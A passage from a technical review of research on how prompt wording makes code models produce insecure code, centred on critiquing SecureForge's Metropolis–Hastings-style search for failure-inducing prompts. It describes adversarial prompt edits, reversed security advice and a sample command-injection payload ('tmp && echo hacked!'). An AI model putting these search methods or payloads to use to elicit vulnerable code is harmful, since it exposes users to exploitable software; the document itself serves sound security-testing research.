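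| Model | Flawed answers with neutral wording | Change with insecure wording | Change with secure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | +8.3 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | −8.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3% | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1% | +5.6 | −2.8 |

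*A flawed answer has at least one flaw. Changes are in percentage points from the neutral wording.*

If safety training makes models wary of suspicious requests, insecure wording should lower the rate in the commercial models, which have probably had the most such training. It lowered the rate in three of the four, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much. It raised the rate in the three small open models, but also in GPT-5.1, the fourth commercial model.

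If naming a flaw simply reminds the model to avoid it, secure wording should help about as much as insecure wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate did fall by 7 to 8 points with either, but GPT-5.1 Codex's rate fell by 8 points with insecure wording and not at all with secure wording. Safety training may therefore explain the pattern in some models, but these results do not support it as a general explanation. The test is also imperfect, since CIPHER's insecure prompts recommend bad practice, while a prompt based on a CWE description may only mention such practice.

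Across all seven models, secure wording lowered the rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%. Manolov and colleagues found that it often removed the flaw the prompt warned against but left others in place. The most common of these was missing authentication, without which a program cannot detect changes to an encrypted message. If this also holds outside cryptography, the production wording in SecureForge's seeds may do little to prevent flaws it doesn't mention.

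The rates in the table are high partly because GPT-4o counted a missing security step as a flaw unless the prompt assigned that step to another part of the system. In a manual check of 210 answers, about 86% of its verdicts were correct.

### The range of possible edits

Once a search has a seed, it needs a rule for changing it. Researchers have tried edits of very different sizes:

| Edit | Example | What stays the same |
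|---|---|---|
| One character | "otherwise," becomes "otherwiseV" | The task and nearly all the text |
| Three characters | "path" becomes "LotY" | The task, though a word may be lost |
| One token | A similar token takes its place | Most of the wording |
| One phrase removed | "only if the file exists" disappears | Most of the specification |
| Rewording | Synonyms, or requirements in another order | The meaning |
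| Vaguer specification | The request no longer covers error handling | The general aim |
| New task | Removing a subscriber becomes cancelling a booking | The skills and libraries |

Edits near the top of the table show how sensitive a model is to wording. Those near the bottom cover more of what users might ask for, but they also change what the program has to do, so a difference in failure rate may come entirely from the changed task.

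### Changing one to three characters, or one token

Sternfeld and colleagues tested the three smallest kinds of edit on CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 edited versions. Six had one character replaced by a random letter, six had three characters replaced, and six had the whole token replaced by one of the ten tokens that the model represents most similarly to it.

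The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. Across 108 CWEval tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, the three models wrote more than 700,000 programs.

In the archive example from the first section, DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked out where each file would end up and stopped if that was outside the destination folder. After the one-character edit to the prompt, the model wrote a differently organised program that checked only that the archive and the folder existed, then extracted everything.

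The original program passed the security test but was not entirely safe. It compared the two paths character by character, so if the destination was `/tmp/out`, it would also accept a file to be written to `/tmp/out_evil`.

In another example, Qwen3-Coder had to write a C++ function that lists the contents of a folder chosen by the user. The original program passed the folder's name to the `ls` command as a separate argument. When "path" in the description became "LotY", a change of three characters, the model joined the folder's name to the command as text. A user could then enter `tmp && echo hacked!` to run the second command as well.

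On average, the harm from an edit increased through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. The most sensitive places included parameter names and worked examples of input and output. At most positions, only a few of the 18 versions changed the result, so the effect also depended on the particular replacement.

Some edits made the code safer. One prompt asked Qwen3-Coder for a function that adds a user ID to a web address, with `aBc123` as the example ID. Changing that example or the words "user ID" often led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its training data when an important part of the prompt is damaged.

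In their main charts, Sternfeld and colleagues count a task as affected if at least ten edits changed the result. That is less than 1% of the versions of a typical task, so these results do not mean that most typing errors are dangerous. In Python, many tasks were affected, but only a small share of the edits to each one had any effect. In Go, fewer tasks were affected, but a larger share of the edits to each one had an effect. A search can try thousands of edits to find a rare harmful one, whereas a user makes only a few typing errors.

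### What a changed result at temperature 0 shows

Running the main experiment at temperature 0 makes the results stable, but it hides the size of the change in p_fail. Suppose that one token decides whether a program is safe, and compare two invented edits:

| | Chance of the unsafe token before | Chance after | Program at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 49% | 51% | Changes from safe to unsafe |
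| Edit B | 5% | 45% | Stays safe |

Edit A raises the failure rate at temperature 1.0 by two percentage points, which barely changes what users would experience. Edit B makes unsafe code nine times as likely, but an experiment at temperature 0 would miss it. A changed result at temperature 0 shows only that the edit pushed the model across the threshold between safe and unsafe code, and the model may already have been very close to that threshold.

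The second experiment by Sternfeld and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 0.8, which comes closer to measuring p_fail. They compared the numbers of passes and failures for the original and edited prompts with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. The results were similar overall. For every combination of model and language, some tasks had at least one edit that made a statistically significant difference.

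With so few answers, only large differences can be significant. If all ten answers to the original prompt pass, the difference reaches the usual 5% threshold only when at least five of the ten answers to the edited prompt fail, even before the correction. The second experiment is therefore better evidence than the first that a tiny edit can change p_fail a lot. It does not measure the size of a typical change, and smaller changes would mostly go undetected.

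### Predicting the result from the model's hidden state

Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict which edited prompts would fail before the model wrote any code. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. They trained small classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure.

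They measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The mean AUC was 0.753 for weaknesses in input handling, such as SQL injection, where the program has to check or transform user input, and 0.674 for weaknesses in secure defaults, where the program has to use a safe setting, such as a strong encryption key.

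Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall structure of a program early, including whether it will check the input. A setting such as key length can depend on a single token much later. Two exceptions fit this idea. Weak AES encryption takes several lines to fix, and its AUC of 0.761 was relatively high for a default. Fixing XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML documents, changes only the query and its arguments, and the AUC was only 0.640.

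The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.009). But Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into groups by hand and describe the groups as patterns they saw in the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. They say the division still needs independent confirmation.

In principle, a search could use such a classifier to avoid generating code for proposals that are likely to be safe, but these classifiers would be of little use to SecureForge. Each one covers a single combination of model, language and weakness, and the researchers trained it on edited versions of the same prompts they used to test it. SecureForge's proposals are new tasks. Also, companies that offer models only through an API do not usually reveal the hidden state.

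### Removing phrases and rewording the request

Cicalese and colleagues removed larger pieces of text, but the overall share of programs flagged changed little. In Python, CodeQL flagged 37% to 41% of the programs written from the original prompts, depending on the model, and 39% to 45% of those written from prompts with a phrase missing. They describe this as a decrease, but their table shows an increase for all three models. In C, the share stayed below 1.5% with or without the phrase.

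They report a much stronger effect of position. When the missing phrase came from the sixth sentence of a Python prompt, 86% to 100% of the programs were unsafe. But only long prompts have a sixth sentence, and long prompts may describe riskier programs. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they compared each position with all the other edited prompts, not with the originals of the same prompts. Comparing each edited prompt with its own original would separate the effect of position from the riskiness of the program.

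*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, which covers 165 Python tasks, found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning had little effect on average. Each prompt had two additional versions, one with different words and sentence structures and one with the requirements in a different order. For the best-formed prompts, the rate of improper handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) was 23.1% with the original wording and about 21% with each of the other versions. The largest difference for any category among these prompts was about five percentage points.

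However, if rewording makes some prompts safer and others less safe, the average can stay the same while individual failure rates change a great deal. The purpose of a search is to find the individual prompts with these large changes.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording prompts affects three methods for making models write more secure code, including SafeCoder. In some versions, GPT-4o rewrote comments in the prompts as a beginner's informal questions. In others, it reversed security advice, such as changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Under the full range of edits, only 3% to 17% of the answers were both secure and functional. Some of these edits openly ask for insecure code, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an informal style. The standard was also strict, since the analysers, the functional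 tests and a language-model judge all had to agree.

### Making the specification vaguer

The four levels of prompt quality in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* differ in how much they specify:

- **L0** reads like the work of an expert engineer, with a precise and complete description.
- **L1** conveys the main steps clearly but only sketches some of the unusual cases.
- **L2** gives the goal and a rough structure, but omits details such as data types, parameter validation and error handling.
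- **L3** gives only a general aim, as a beginner might, and can contain contradictory requirements.

The researchers kept the prompts similar in length and excluded security instructions at every level. A language model then checked the code against a template that experts had written for each weakness. The rates below cover only programs that met their functional requirements.

| Weakness | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
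|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) | 23.12% | 26.88% | 32.66% | 58.59% |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 13.59% | 15.00% | 27.81% | 49.84% |
| Protection mechanism failure (CWE-693) | 31.87% | 32.38% | 35.50% | 38.00% |
| Improper neutralisation, including SQL injection (CWE-707) | 31.25% | 32.62% | 27.12% | 30.75% |
| Incorrect calculation (CWE-682) | 4.79% | 4.58% | 4.79% | 4.38% |

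The increase for CWE-703 is far larger than the effect of rewording, but it partly follows from how the researchers defined the levels. L2 prompts omit error handling, and CWE-703 covers poor error handling. A programmer who received the same incomplete request might make the same mistake. L3 prompts also contain contradictions, so the model has to decide which requirements to ignore.

Vaguer prompts did not increase injection flaws. The researchers suggest that, for these tasks, a precise description can lead the model to the simplest solution, such as joining strings into a database command. Making prompts less specific would therefore do little to help a search for prompts that produce SQL injection flaws.

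The overall trend also appeared when three language models judged the code by majority vote, and in versions of the tasks for Java and C/C++. It is less clear how reliably the prompts fit their levels. The paper reports an agreement of 0.89 between the experts and a language model that checked the prompts, but a note under the table marks this figure as a placeholder.

### SecureForge's edits: a new task at every step

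The edit that Einstein and colleagues call a rephrasing changes the task as well as the wording. They instruct a language model to write a "meaningfully different" task that uses the same libraries and skills, and they rule out versions that only change the names. The request for a function that removes an email address from a mailing list might become a request for one that cancels a hotel booking by its reference number. Both programs have to put a user's input into a database command, so both can have the same flaw.

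Changing a seed's task while keeping its libraries helps build a large and varied collection. A booking system, for example, is a new situation in which the same weakness can occur, whereas correcting a typing error in the seed would add almost nothing. Keeping the libraries also makes the model more likely to write unsafe code for the new task, because many flaws come from using a particular library unsafely.

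But the search cannot show which words caused a failure. If the mailing-list prompt fails 20% of the time and the hotel prompt 60%, the difference might come from the wording or from hotel bookings being the harder task. To separate the two, researchers would have to make small edits to a prompt the search had found, as Sternfeld and colleagues did with CWEval's prompts.

The changes also accumulate, because every accepted proposal becomes the starting point for the next edit. Each chain makes three preliminary steps and then 32 more. After a dozen accepted edits, the task may have little in common with the seed apart from its libraries. SecureForge's sampling rule also depends on the assumption that the language model is as likely to turn the hotel task into the mailing-list task as the other way round, which is harder to justify when a single edit changes the task this much.

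A chain can also drift away from benign prompts. The rephrasing instruction does not forbid the language model from mentioning flaws, and Einstein and colleagues describe their filters only as part of the seed stage. In a sample result in their documentation, the search moves from a request for "proper sanitization" to "Build a web app that concatenates user input directly into SQL query strings." All five answers to the second prompt were unsafe, but only because the models followed the prompt. The sample may be invented for illustration, but a search that favours high failure rates will favour such prompts whenever they appear, unless it also applies the seed filters to every proposal.

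## Markov chain Monte Carlo over prompts

After estimating how often a proposed prompt fails, the search needs a rule for deciding whether to move to it. Einstein and colleagues want many different failing prompts, so they try to sample from the failure distribution, p(x | F), in which each prompt appears in proportion to the failures it causes. If the search moved only when the proposal failed more often than the current prompt, it would climb towards one very bad prompt and stay there. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), an earlier paper on safety validation that Kochenderfer co-wrote, this is the main drawback of searches for a single failure, which tend to end at one example, such as the most extreme or the most likely.

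### Why the failure distribution is hard to sample

To draw prompts directly from the failure distribution, a program would need the probability of each one:

p(x | F) = p_user(x) · p_fail(x) / P(F)

The program can estimate p_fail(x), but it can't compute P(F), the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Without P(F), it can work out that one prompt should appear twice as often as another, but not how often either should appear.

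Anyone with a large, representative log of users' requests could avoid this problem by drawing requests at random, generating one program for each, and keeping the requests whose program was unsafe. The kept requests would be an exact sample from p(x | F). At the 4.5% failure rate of the made-up example in the first section, each kept request would take about 22 rollouts. But few researchers outside the companies that run the models have such a log, and the number of rollouts needed rises as failures become rarer.

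Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the prompts, with steps designed so that in the long run it visits each prompt in proportion to its target probability. Each step uses only the ratio between the target probabilities of two prompts, so the constant P(F) cancels.

### Detailed balance and the acceptance rule

Write π(x) for the target probability of prompt x, which here is p(x | F). Write g(x' | x) for the chance that the rewriting model turns prompt x into prompt x', and A(x → x') for the chance that the search accepts this move. The Metropolis–Hastings method chooses A so that the chain moves from x to x' exactly as often as it moves back:

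π(x) · g(x' | x) · A(x → x') = π(x') · g(x | x') · A(x' → x)

Statisticians call this condition detailed balance. The left side is the chance that the chain is at x, proposes x' and accepts it, and the right side is the chance of the reverse move. If the two sides are equal for every pair of prompts, a chain that has reached the target proportions keeps them, because each prompt gains as much probability as it loses at each step.

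Rearranging the condition gives the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

A(x → x') / A(x' → x) = R

R = π(x') · g(x | x') / [π(x) · g(x' | x)]

Many pairs of acceptance probabilities have this ratio. Rejected proposals are wasted work, so the method makes both probabilities as large as possible by setting the larger one to 1. If R is at least 1, the search always accepts the move from x to x' and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/R. If R is below 1, it accepts the move with probability R and always accepts the reverse. One formula covers both cases:

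A(x → x') = min(1, R)

With the failure distribution as the target, P(F) appears above and below the line and drops out:

R = [p_user(x') / p_user(x)] · [p_fail(x') / p_fail(x)] · [g(x | x') / g(x' | x)]

Detailed balance keeps a chain at the target distribution once it is there. To reach the target from any starting prompt, the chain must also be irreducible, meaning that its proposals can eventually lead from any prompt to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that it does not return to a prompt only at fixed intervals. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) applies these two conditions to chains over a model's answers. Even when both conditions hold, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the chain must run for enough steps to reach the target.

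### SecureForge's simplified rule

Of the three ratios in R, SecureForge can estimate only the one for p_fail. Einstein and colleagues remove the other two by assumption. They treat all fluent prompts as equally likely, which sets the ratio of p_user values to 1. They also assume that the rewriting model is as likely to turn x into x' as x' into x, which sets the ratio of g values to 1. This leaves

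A(x → x') = min(1, p_fail(x') / p_fail(x))

The paper prints the ratio without the min(1, ·), so the acceptance probability can exceed 1. The omission probably makes no difference to the program. A typical implementation draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposal if the number is below the ratio, so it always accepts when the ratio is above 1.

### A chain over three prompts

Suppose there are only three prompts, with failure probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewriting model proposes each of the other two half the time. The search always accepts a move from 0.3 to 0.6. It accepts the reverse move half the time, because 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. It accepts a move from 0.6 to 0.1 one time in six. After a rejection, the chain stays at the current prompt and counts it again.

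The table gives the chance of finding the chain at each prompt if it starts at the one that fails least:

| Step | Prompt at 0.6 | Prompt at 0.3 | Prompt at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Long run | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The long-run shares are proportional to the failure probabilities, and here they are equal because the probabilities happen to add up to 1. The chain is close to its target after three steps, but it has only three prompts to visit and can move between any two of them in one step.

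The average failure probability of the three prompts is 0.33, but the average along the chain is 0.46 because the chain spends more time at prompts that fail more often. Squaring the failure probabilities in the acceptance rule would shift the shares to 78%, 20% and 2%, and still higher powers would approach a search for the single worst prompt. SecureForge's rule favors the worst prompts less strongly, so the chain still spends time at prompts that fail only sometimes.

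### 250 seeds, 35 steps and 80,000 prompts

SecureForge runs a separate chain from each of 250 seeds. Each chain takes 3 burn-in steps, which the search discards to reduce the influence of the starting point, and then 32 steps that it keeps, for a total of 250 × 32 = 8,000 prompts. The paper reports 80,000 prompts, which is almost certainly the total over ten models. Each model needs its own chains because acceptance depends on how often that model fails, and *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article on SecureForge from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists ten models under test, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5.4.

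The 8,000 entries for a model may contain far fewer different prompts. A Metropolis–Hastings chain has to count the current prompt again after every rejection, since these repeats give the worse prompts their extra weight. If the search rejected half of its proposals, about 4,000 of the prompts would be different. If the tool saved every proposal it tested, the collection would contain more different prompts but would no longer follow the chain's proportions.

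GPT-5.4 writes the proposals. Its instructions include the current task but not which earlier prompts led to unsafe code, so it can't target such prompts. Only the acceptance rule steers the search towards them.

The tool can also keep a second chain for each seed, containing prompts that lead to safe code. Einstein and colleagues write in the documentation that the purpose is to explore the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. In the sample output, the prompt that openly requests unsafe SQL commands has a safe counterpart that requests "parameterized statements". Both prompts specify the method, so comparing them reveals little about how harmless wording affects security. Comparing two similar prompts that leave the method open would be more informative.

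### The comparison with repeated rephrasing

To test whether the chain helps, Einstein and colleagues compared it with a simpler procedure that keeps rephrasing the original seed and has no acceptance rule. The chain was up to twice as successful at finding new prompts that led to unsafe code.

A gain of this size is plausible. If a chain visits prompts in proportion to p_fail, its average failure probability is

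mean + variance / mean

where the mean and variance are those of the prompts it would visit if it accepted everything. Suppose that these prompts fail 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A working chain would then average 0.25 + 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.50, twice as much. If all the prompts failed equally often, the chain would gain nothing.

But the experiment does not test whether the chain samples prompts in the right proportions. Any procedure that keeps prompts with high failure rates and drops the others would also beat plain rephrasing. The acceptance rule is also not the only difference between the two procedures, since the chain edits the last accepted prompt while plain rephrasing returns to the seed each time. Both were scored with Semgrep, so some of the gain may come from prompts that trigger false alarms.

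A chain that accepts every proposal would be a better control, because it would differ from SecureForge's only in the acceptance rule. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) reports this comparison for a related method, which searches for a rule, written in ordinary language, that explains a set of labelled examples. A language model proposes a revised rule, and the program accepts or rejects it according to how well it fits a batch of examples. In one task, the label depended on whether the sum of a number's digits was even. Accuracy on this task was 22.2 percentage points higher when the program could reject proposals than when it accepted them all.

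Zhang and colleagues gave their rewriting model the current rule's errors, so its proposals already tended towards improvement. The acceptance step still helped a great deal. It probably matters at least as much in SecureForge, where the rewriting model gets no such information.

### Treating all fluent prompts as equally likely

The assumption of equal likelihood changes what the chain samples. With p_user removed from the rule, even a perfect chain visits prompts in proportion to p_fail alone. For the three made-up prompts from the first section, the difference is large:

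| Prompt | Share of users' requests | Failure probability | Share of users' failures | Share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 16% | 1% |
| B | 29% | 10% | 64% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 20% | 89% |

Prompt B causes most of the failures that users encounter, but the chain would spend only a tenth of its time on it. It would spend nearly all the rest on a request that hardly anyone makes. A developer who used the collection to decide what to fix first would start with that rare request instead of prompt B.

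Other researchers have kept a term for how likely each prompt is. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that would lead a small open model to a given answer. Methods that only maximise the probability of the answer tend to find nonsensical strings of tokens, so *BayesPrompt* samples questions in proportion to P(answer | question) · P(question), where P(question) is the probability that a language model gives to the question. On 371 question-answer pairs, its Metropolis–Hastings sampler produced the most fluent questions of the methods compared, but the model's confidence in the answers was slightly lower than with the original questions.

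SecureForge would need something like this factor to reflect how often people make each request, but not to avoid nonsense, because its rewriting model already writes fluent English. A general language model's probabilities would be a poor substitute for those frequencies, because they favour short texts and the chain would drift towards very short requests. A model trained on recorded coding sessions would come closer, if the sessions were typical.

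### When rewording is easier in one direction

The second assumption is that rewording is symmetric. Take two prompts, x and x', that fail equally often, so that SecureForge always accepts a move between them. Suppose that the rewriting model turns x into x' 40% of the time but turns x' into x only 10% of the time. The moves balance only when the chain is at x' four times as often as at x:

0.2 × 0.40 = 0.8 × 0.10

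The chain therefore spends 80% of its time at x' and 20% at x, although it should spend equal time at each. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule would correct this by accepting only a quarter of the proposed moves from x to x'.

With more prompts, the errors combine into a hidden bias toward some tasks. If the search accepted every proposal, the rewriting model alone would determine the long-run share of visits to each prompt, m(x). If, in that chain, moves between any two prompts are equally frequent in both directions, SecureForge's rule produces a chain that visits prompts in proportion to m(x) · p_fail(x), where m(x) has replaced p_user(x). The chain then samples failures among the tasks that GPT-5.4 tends to write, which may or may not resemble the tasks that users bring.

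*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how symmetric rewording is. Eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row. At each step, the study measured how predictable the new version was given the old one, and how predictable the old version was given the new one. At first, the old version was much less predictable from the new one than the reverse. After several rounds, both directions were about equally predictable.

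This later symmetry arose because the models had begun to alternate between two versions of each sentence. Wang and colleagues scored each paraphrase's similarity to the one two steps earlier, with 1 meaning identical text, and GPT-4o averaged 0.81. Raising the temperature, switching between models and changing the instructions did not stop the cycles, though a more complex instruction requiring variety lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. A chain that cycles like this satisfies the symmetry assumption but adds few new prompts.

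SecureForge probably falls into such cycles less often, because its instruction is to write a new task, which leaves far more options than a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues also kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which encourages repetition, and they recommend choosing one at random instead. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier.

Chains from different seeds could still converge on similar tasks. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies an idea from research on culture to language models. When people retell a story repeatedly, small changes in a consistent direction can move different starting versions towards the same kind of text. In SecureForge, varied database tasks might gradually become tasks about product catalogues or booking systems. The acceptance rule would not prevent this because it compares only failure rates.

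### Whether the search could correct for asymmetric rewording

Researchers who make small edits can keep the correction for asymmetric proposals. Nando Tezoh and colleagues replace, insert or delete one or two tokens at a time and calculate the probability of each edit and its reverse from the model's token probabilities. *BayesPO* (2026) also includes the correction, because it uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, which makes its proposals asymmetric.

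Einstein and colleagues rewrite the whole prompt through an API, which usually doesn't provide the probabilities needed for the Metropolis-Hastings correction. They could compute these with an open rewriting model, but the correction might then almost stop the chain from moving. Suppose a rewritten prompt has 100 tokens and each is on average 10% more probable in one direction than in the other. Over the whole prompt, the difference grows to a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, so the search would reject nearly every move in the more probable direction.

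The kind of task matters more here than the exact wording of a prompt. Researchers could sort the proposals into broad types, such as booking systems and mailing lists, and count how often the rewriting model changes a prompt from each type to each of the others. Large differences between the counts in opposite directions would show which tasks the collection over-represents. This would require only the text of the proposals, which the search already produces.

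### Noisy estimates and pseudo-marginal sampling

The acceptance rule uses p_fail(x), but the search can only estimate it from a few rollouts. Two prompts that each fail 10% of the time can easily receive estimates of 0.125 and 0.25 under the uniform prior, as in the earlier example. The search would then always accept a move to the prompt with the higher estimate and reject half of the moves back, even though both prompts fail equally often.

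Noise of this kind does not have to spoil the sampling. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, analysed two ways of using estimates in the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They differ in how they treat the current point:

| | Exact probabilities | New estimates at every step | Estimate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | Known value | Estimated again at each step | Estimate from when the chain arrived |
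| Proposal | Known value | New estimate | New estimate |
| Long-run result | The target | An approximation to the target | The target, if the estimates are unbiased |

The method is exact because it keeps an estimate even though that estimate could be wrong. Andrieu and Roberts treat the prompt and the random numbers behind its estimate as a single state, and the chain obeys detailed balance over these larger states. The chain stays too long at a prompt whose estimate is high by chance, and too briefly at the same prompt when its estimate is low. If the estimates are never negative and are correct on average, the two effects cancel.

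SecureForge appears to keep its estimates, since the documentation shows one pair of counts for each prompt. But the estimates are biased, because the prior pulls them towards one half. When a chain keeps biased estimates, it samples in proportion to their average value instead of the true p_fail. With a uniform prior and SecureForge's stopping rule, the averages are as follows:

| True failure probability | Average estimate |
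|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |

A prompt that fails 10% of the time should appear ten times as often as one that fails 1% of the time, but in this chain it would appear only about 1.3 times as often.

The same bias keeps the chain moving. Estimates can range only from 0.125 to 0.875, so the search accepts even the worst proposal at least one time in seven. In Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks, by contrast, one additional error in a batch made a proposal about 19 times less likely under their scoring function, and they warn that their chains can get stuck after finding a good rule.

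The search could satisfy the conditions exactly, with much less compute, by generating a single rollout for each proposal and estimating p_fail as 1 if the rollout is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. This estimate is correct on average, because a prompt that fails 30% of the time gets a 1 in 30% of cases. Each seed has already produced an unsafe rollout, so the chain starts with an estimate of 1. The acceptance rule is then to move if the new rollout is unsafe and otherwise stay. If rewording is symmetric, this chain visits prompts exactly in proportion to p_fail.

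The chain would reject more of its proposals and would not measure each prompt's failure rate during the search. But a researcher who needs reliable rates has to generate new rollouts afterward anyway.

### Chains that stay near their seeds

A chain of 35 steps can cover only a small part of the space of coding requests. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) warns that Metropolis–Hastings chains over text can need exponentially many steps to converge if the proposals or starting points are poor. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) explains that when the target distribution has several separate regions of high probability, a chain can also get stuck in one and miss the others.

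SecureForge's failures form separate regions. Prompts that lead to SQL injection use database libraries, while prompts that lead to path traversal work with files. SecureForge's edits keep the current prompt's libraries, so a chain that starts with a database task is very unlikely to reach a file upload task, even after thousands of steps. In practice the chain is not irreducible, so the guarantee of converging to the target distribution from any starting point doesn't apply across all the regions.

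Starting from many seeds ensures that the collection covers many types of weakness, but it also fixes each type's share. The 250 seeds include ten for each of the 25 weaknesses, and each seed starts a chain that contributes 32 prompts. Each weakness therefore supplies 320 prompts per model, or 4% of the collection, however often the model makes that mistake. The acceptance rule can change the balance only among prompts within a chain, so a developer can't learn from the collection which weakness causes the most failures.

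Convergence is more realistic within one group of related tasks, but three burn-in steps are very few. If the search accepts half of its proposals, three steps make only one or two edits, and some chains will still be at the seed when the search starts to keep prompts. One could test convergence by running several chains for the same weakness from different seeds and comparing the tasks and failure rates they settle on. If the chains still differed after 35 steps, the results would reflect the choice of seeds.

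Staying near the seeds is useful for building a test collection because it keeps the prompts relevant to the weaknesses the researchers chose. Chains that wandered freely might all end up among the few types of task that models fail most often.

### Sampling that is "MH-inspired"

Einstein and colleagues call their method "MH-inspired" and justify the simplifications by citing tractability and diversity. Running the full Metropolis-Hastings rule would have required values for p_user and the rewriting probabilities, and they wanted a large, varied set of prompts that often make the model fail.

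Zhang and colleagues made nearly the same simplifications for the same reason. They dropped the prior and the correction for asymmetric proposals because they could not compute either. They acknowledge that this breaks detailed balance, and they call the result a pragmatic, "MCMC-like" algorithm whose target is close to the intended one. How close depends on the ratios they left out, so the claim is largely unsupported without measurements of those ratios. Their stronger argument is that the simplified acceptance step clearly improved predictions that they could check against known answers.

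SecureForge can be defended on the same practical grounds. Its chain finds failing prompts more often than repeated rephrasing does, and its edits produce new tasks instead of small variations on old ones. Neither advantage depends on exact sampling. SecureForge is therefore good at generating varied failures, and the prompts it collects are a reasonable source of test cases.

The defence does not cover conclusions about proportions. If 30% of the prompts for a weakness involve login pages, that could be because login pages are risky, because GPT-5.4 tends to write tasks about them, or because the seed prompts were about them. The name Metropolis–Hastings could lead readers to treat such proportions as meaningful, as they would be in a chain that met all of the method's conditions.

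The experiments also don't settle whether a simpler rule would work as well. For example, the search could keep every proposal whose estimate is above 0.3 and choose the next starting point at random from those it has kept. This rule would have no theoretical target, but SecureForge's chain has none either once its assumptions fail, and the rule would avoid filling the collection with repeats.

### The cost of the search

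Generating code takes most of the compute. Running 35 steps, including burn-in, from each of 250 seeds produces 8,750 proposals per model. With 6 to 14 rollouts per proposal, the search generates 52,500 to 122,500 programs per model, or about 0.5 to 1.2 million for all ten. A full set of chains for safe prompts would roughly double these numbers.

Einstein and colleagues give an average cost of $150, based on 50 million tokens at $15 per million, but that many tokens at that price would cost $750. The total would be right if the price were $3 per million or if the procedure used 10 million tokens. A mistake in the price seems more likely, because 10 million tokens spread over 52,500 rollouts would leave about 190 for each prompt and program together, which is too few for many of these tasks. Even 50 million would leave at most about 950 per rollout, so models that reason at length before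 writing code could cost considerably more.

With one rollout per proposal, the same 35 steps would need only 8,750 programs per model. Alternatively, the search could use 52,500 rollouts to run chains of 210 steps from every seed, but it would also have to generate six times as many rewritten prompts.

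## From failing prompts to a failure rate, including rare failures

A search for failing prompts finds many prompts that fail often. To estimate how often users will receive unsafe code, a developer also needs to know how common each kind of request is, which the search does not measure.

### Why the average along a chain is not the failure rate

Suppose that users send two kinds of request. The first kind makes up 98% of requests and leads to unsafe code 1% of the time. The second makes up 2% and leads to unsafe code half the time. The overall failure rate is

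P(F) = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0198

so users receive unsafe code about 2% of the time. Each kind of request causes about half of the failures. A chain that samples perfectly from the failure distribution, p(x | F), therefore spends about half its time on each kind, and the prompts it visits have an average failure probability of

0.495 × 0.01 + 0.505 × 0.50 ≈ 0.26

The 26% is 13 times the rate that users experience, even though the sampling is correct. It measures the chance that a request will lead to unsafe code again after it has just done so.

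No fixed correction can convert between the chain's average and P(F). If every request failed 26% of the time, the chain's average would also be 26%, but P(F) would be 26% too.

### Working back from the chain to P(F)

In principle, one can still recover P(F) from a perfect chain by averaging 1 / p_fail(x) instead of p_fail(x). Over the failure distribution, this average is

E[1 / p_fail(x)] = Σₓ p(x | F) / p_fail(x)

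Replacing p(x | F) with p_user(x) · p_fail(x) / P(F) cancels p_fail(x) and leaves

E[1 / p_fail(x)] = Σₓ p_user(x) / P(F) = 1 / P(F)

because the shares of all requests add up to 1. Therefore

P(F) = 1 / E[1 / p_fail(x)]

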